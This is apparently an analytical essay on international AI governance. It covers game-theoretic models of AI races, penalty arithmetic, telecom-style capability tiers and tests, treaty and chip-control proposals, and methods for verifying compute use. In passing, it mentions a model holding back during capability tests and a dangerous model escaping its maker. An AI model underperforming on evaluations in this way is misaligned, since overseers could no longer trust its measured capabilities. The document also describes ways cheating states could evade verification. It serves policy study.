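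Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects case studies of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The company concluded that which functions AI governance needs matters more than which institution it resembles. It lists four functions: managing global risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement and widening access to resources. This advice is sensible, although Microsoft sells AI and may prefer a loose network of bodies to one strong regulator. The telecom bodies are a strong precedent for setting common standards but a weak one for managing global risks, because they were not asked to keep dangerous phones off the market.

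### Three games

Game theory explains why an agreement on radio designs can last without enforcement while a limit on AI may not. Suppose two countries must choose between radio designs A and B. If both choose A, the first country gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose different designs, each gets 1, because equipment costs more and phones don't work abroad.

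Each country has a favourite, so they may argue for years. But once both have chosen A, switching to B would cut the second country's payoff from 2 to 1. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such an agreement self-enforcing. He uses the term only when leaving itself immediately hurts the country that leaves, without anyone having to punish it.

Krasner (1991) argues in *Global Communications and National Power* that in most disputes over global communications, the parties agreed that some common arrangement was better than none but fought over which one. Power usually decided the outcome. Where one side could get what it wanted alone, as in radio broadcasting, no international arrangement emerged. Where the parties needed one another, as in dividing up the radio spectrum, they made rules and changed them as the balance of power shifted. The fight between Qualcomm and Ericsson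 over 3G fits this account well, because each could block the other.

A limit on AI capabilities may be a different game. Suppose each country can either hold back from building a dangerous model or race to build it. The first number in each cell is the first country's payoff.

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first races | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
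| Only the second races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing scores 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, it scores 2 instead of 1. So both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each country still gains by breaking the promise. Stein concludes that agreements to hold back have to define cheating precisely and give each party a way to detect it, and he gives the Soviet-American arms control agreements as an example.

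The assurance game differs in one respect: a country that races alone gets less than it would if both held back. This could be true if a dangerous model is as likely to escape from its maker or help criminals at home as it is to hurt a rival. Each country now wants to do whatever the other does. Let *q* be the chance, in one government's estimate, that the other holds back. Then:

expected payoff from holding back = 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*

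expected payoff from racing = 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Holding back is better when *q* is above one half. A government that puts *q* at 40 percent will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.4 and holding back has 2.2. If credible test results raise its estimate to 70 percent, it will hold back without being threatened, because holding back now has an expected payoff of 3.1 and racing has 2.7. Stein's example of this game is extradition, where some states hand over fugitives on an informal understanding and others want a treaty first, purely for reassurance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same test results would not change the government's choice, because racing is one point better at every value of *q*.

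It is hard to tell which game governments are in, because the payoffs depend on what they believe. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military superiority is probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has promised to follow some industry-wide safety measures when it is confident that its rivals are doing so. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe such a promise.

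The two countries may also have different payoffs. Suppose the first is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it does better by racing whatever the second does, while the second would prefer to hold back if it trusted the first to do the same. The first races, so the second does too. An agreement would then have to deter the first country and reassure the second, and identical duties might not be the best way to do this.

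The technology also doesn't settle the question for good. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article with small changes, describes how countries shared out radio frequencies by registering the ones they had claimed, which others mostly avoided. As more states became independent, the bands filled up, and scarcity turned a simple coordination problem into one that needed stricter rules. Some newcomers then preferred a jammed frequency to none, hoping that the other broadcaster would give up, and they demanded central planning.

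### What deterrence would take

A penalty can change the prisoner's dilemma if cheats expect to lose more than they gain:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose secretly breaking a limit is worth $10 billion to a country, and it keeps this gain even if others find out. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion to deter it. If better monitoring raises the chance to 50 percent, a penalty above $20 billion is enough. Monitoring and punishment can therefore partly replace each other, but a huge penalty does little when detection is very unlikely.

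Existing penalties for companies are small by this measure. California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million would deter only a company that expected to gain less than that, even if the state caught every violation. The EU can fine a developer 3 percent of global turnover, which is $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in sales. With a 20 percent chance of detection, that fine would outweigh a gain of up to $600 million. The company also risks its reputation and its access to the European market, so the deterrent is somewhat larger than the fine alone.

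States are harder to punish, since no court can enforce a penalty against a large power, and trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. A state that considers cheating may also doubt that others will carry out the punishment they threaten. Repeated dealings sometimes make up for weak penalties, because a country that cheats today loses cooperation tomorrow. Stein is sceptical that this works often between states, because they cannot count on their dealings continuing indefinitely, and the stakes are so high that they fear being exploited even once. AI would be an especially difficult case if one side expected its lead to be permanent.

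### How much the other differences matter

Applicants want to pass a telecom test, while AI developers have a reason to avoid crossing a capability threshold because doing so brings new duties. Even so, some companies have declared that their models needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model in 2025, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating in 2026. A high rating can impress customers as well as worry regulators, and a company that hides a danger risks a scandal.

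These declarations are encouraging, but they were fairly easy to make. Each company had chosen its own safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating. A developer would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet if the rating meant waiting six months for a foreign government's approval. It would therefore be sensible to make the first duties in a shared tier quick to carry out, and to reserve delays for models that outside testers find dangerous.

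The difference in speed looks like a more serious problem. 3GPP plans to spend about two years on its first 6G release after approving the work, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time. But parts of a standard can change at different rates. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett and colleagues, 2021) recommends that certification schemes emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as AI changes. Telecom engineers do something similar when they keep a specification frozen while Task Force 160 updates the test code every two or three months. AI tiers would need the same separation, but the tests would have to change much faster.

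A few companies also hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. Telecom is similar, as eight manufacturers did the preparatory work for the 6G requirements. But AI lacks a strong group to negotiate with the developers. In the Global Certification Forum, operators had as much power as manufacturers and enough expertise to argue with them. Government institutes could take the operators' role, since they already employ people who can build hard tests, but they would have to keep those people even though developers can usually pay more.

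Of the differences from telecom, open weights are the hardest to address. A developer that publishes a model's files can't recall them, whereas an operator can stop selling a faulty phone. Anyone who downloads the files can also remove the model's safeguards or train it further. Testing an open model after release is useful for research but comes too late to enforce a limit. An agreement would have to require tests before publication, with the safeguards off and some extra training, to estimate what a skilled outsider could do with the model. However, governments can test a published foreign model without anybody's permission, so a false test result would be easier to expose.

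### A design that keeps what transfers

Governments could borrow shared definitions, versioned tests, accredited evaluators and mutual recognition from telecom without settling which kind of strategic game they are in. An example with a single level of hacking ability shows how these would work together.

The parties would first define the capability level. They might agree, for example, that a model reaches it by taking control of a simulated company network at least once in 30 attempts, with up to $200 spent on each attempt, no help after the first instruction, and its safeguards turned off. The definition would also specify the network's defences and where the attacker starts. Each government would still decide which safeguards a model at this level needs.

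Definitions of this kind can be a first step toward stricter agreements. Cihon gives the example of ozone protection, where countries first signed a framework convention and later agreed on binding controls in the Montreal Protocol. This is weak evidence for AI, because a country may agree to define a danger and still refuse to limit it. But a limit would be almost impossible to enforce without an agreed definition.

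The institutes would write the tests and number the versions. They could keep the rules stable for two years but replace the simulated network every three months, in case the solution had leaked. To keep versions comparable, they would run an older open model on the old and new networks. If it succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts on the old one and only 3 of 30 on the new one, the new network would probably be too hard, and the institutes would adjust it before freezing the version. Developers could propose corrections through a public procedure like 3GPP's change requests, but they could not ask for a different version after seeing their score.

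Such a test would stay useful after all the best models passed it, unlike a ranking of models. Every new frontier model would belong in the tier, and the parties could turn to defining the next tier. They would have to revisit the old tier only if real companies' defences improved so much that breaking into the simulated network no longer mattered.

Evaluators would need accreditation from a body that doesn't test models itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for dividing the work. Public institutes with security clearance would handle tests that need deep access to a model. Private firms could audit a developer's security and management, as auditors already do in other dangerous industries. An accreditor could check evaluators' competence by having each run a public test on the same open model. It could also exclude evaluators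 with ties to a developer, much as the FCC excludes test laboratories with certain owners.

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept the others' results. Scholefield and colleagues expect this to be necessary because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. A government has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own developer's model, so others can usually accept its report that the model reached the level. They have more reason to doubt a report that the model did not.

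Suppose an institute reports that a model failed all 30 attempts. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Another government could challenge the result and ask for an accredited evaluator from a third country, who would bring a sealed test to the developer's premises so that the model could stay there. If the model failed another 30 attempts, the upper limit would fall to about 5 percent, provided that both teams had tried hard and the model had not held back.

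The certificate should therefore state the conditions and the remaining uncertainty, and avoid the word "safe". Scholefield and colleagues quote a warning from the UK's institute that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

The parties also need a rule for doubtful cases. For 5G, the ITU required positive evidence that a technology qualified, so doubt counted against the applicant. Some writers Scholefield and colleagues review want AI developers to face a similar requirement and show that a model is safe before they proceed. They concede that nobody yet knows how to provide full proof. A moderate version would treat a model as having reached the level while a challenge was open. It would also set a deadline for the retest so that a rival government could not use challenges to delay a competitor.

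### What could take the place of spectrum

All this would give governments comparable results but no strong reason to act on them. AI developers need neither spectrum nor roaming, so governments would have to find another way to put pressure on them.

Government purchasing is the easiest tool to use. Ministries could buy only models that an accredited evaluator had tested, much as South Korea began favouring certified products in the 1960s. Cihon also lists procurement among the ways to spread a voluntary standard. A purchasing rule needs no treaty, and several governments acting together would be a large customer. But it would mainly influence companies that want public contracts. It would not restrain a foreign state, and a defence ministry might prefer the more dangerous model.

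In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger means of enforcement. States would found an International AI Organization to certify whole countries, and each national regulator would deal with its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is based on international bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. Since foreign inspectors would not normally deal with companies directly, states with leading developers could protect their secrets more easily.

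The proposal also addresses the weakness of sanctions, which is that each country normally hopes others will bear the cost of punishing a cheat. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate. Members could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

Excluding non-members from trade could work well once the group was large, but in the early years a small group could not threaten much. If the United States or China stayed out, members would lose a great deal of trade by excluding it. Trager and colleagues accept that a few countries may have to start and let others join later, as happened with GSM. Customs officers would also struggle to find out whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design an imported pump. Blocking direct access to the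 model would be easier. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by placing a dangerous project under military authority.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to spectrum. A large training run needs very many of them, and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Access to those chips would give countries already under export controls a reason to join.

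That would let exporters use chips as a reward as well as a threat, but they would have to honour the bargain. The United States might be reluctant to supply a rival that had met every condition. A country that could make enough good chips at home would also have little reason to join. Belfield acknowledges that the plan also depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control over chips less effective.

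Scholefield and colleagues would put the limit itself into a treaty. The treaty would require an international network of AI safety institutes to audit models above a compute threshold during training. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the model. They call the treaty conditional because the pause depends on this finding. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and they think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

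A conditional pause is easier to accept than a fixed ban, since a government can hope that its own models will pass. But governments would then face hard bargaining over the threshold and the meaning of "unacceptable". The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Belfield puts GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at about 2 × 10^21, so the strictest proposal would cover a model far weaker than today's. The existing network of institutes also has no Chinese member and no agreed way to resolve conflicts between its members' results.

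Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. This favours combining the conditional treaty with market access or chips. Purchasing rules could come first, because each government can adopt them alone.

### Checking compliance abroad

Any of these levers requires governments to know when another country has broken the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to limit themselves if they can't trust others to do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the United States and China might verify each other's compliance. It assumes that a state could spend billions of dollars on evading detection, whereas few handset makers would go to such lengths to deceive a testing laboratory.

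Inspectors could start by counting chips and comparing their capacity with the work a country has declared. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed can perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. If the owner's records cover only 80 percent of the chips' time, the unrecorded fifth would be enough to perform another 10^26 operations in under four months. The records therefore have to be nearly complete, and inspectors need a way to check that they are true.

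Spot checks would help detect undeclared training runs. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run, though the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. If 1 percent of the chips were doing secret work and failed to respond, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. With detection that likely, even a moderate penalty would be effective. A faulty chip could also miss the deadline, so inspectors would have to follow up before accusing anybody.

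Cheats could try to defeat these checks in several ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers hidden back doors in the hardware, and how to count compute when a developer repeats operations. It also notes that a model rerun to check a record of its work can give slightly different results each time, which makes an honest discrepancy hard to distinguish from a false record. The paper combines six layers of verification so that a weakness in one need not undermine the whole system. It discusses how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, which would be very difficult in a country that treats whistleblowing as treason.

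Random checks also miss a data centre that nobody has declared. Investigators can use satellites and infrared cameras to look for large buildings and waste heat, and can follow electricity use, customs records and payments. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and special features in the chips. The biggest sites should be fairly easy to find. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

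Small projects are far easier to hide. A thousand H100 chips could perform 6 × 10^23 operations in about two weeks, enough to train a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens written by a larger one. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs long before they could enforce one on hacking ability. To limit hacking ability, governments would have to inspect much smaller computers or accept missing some violations.
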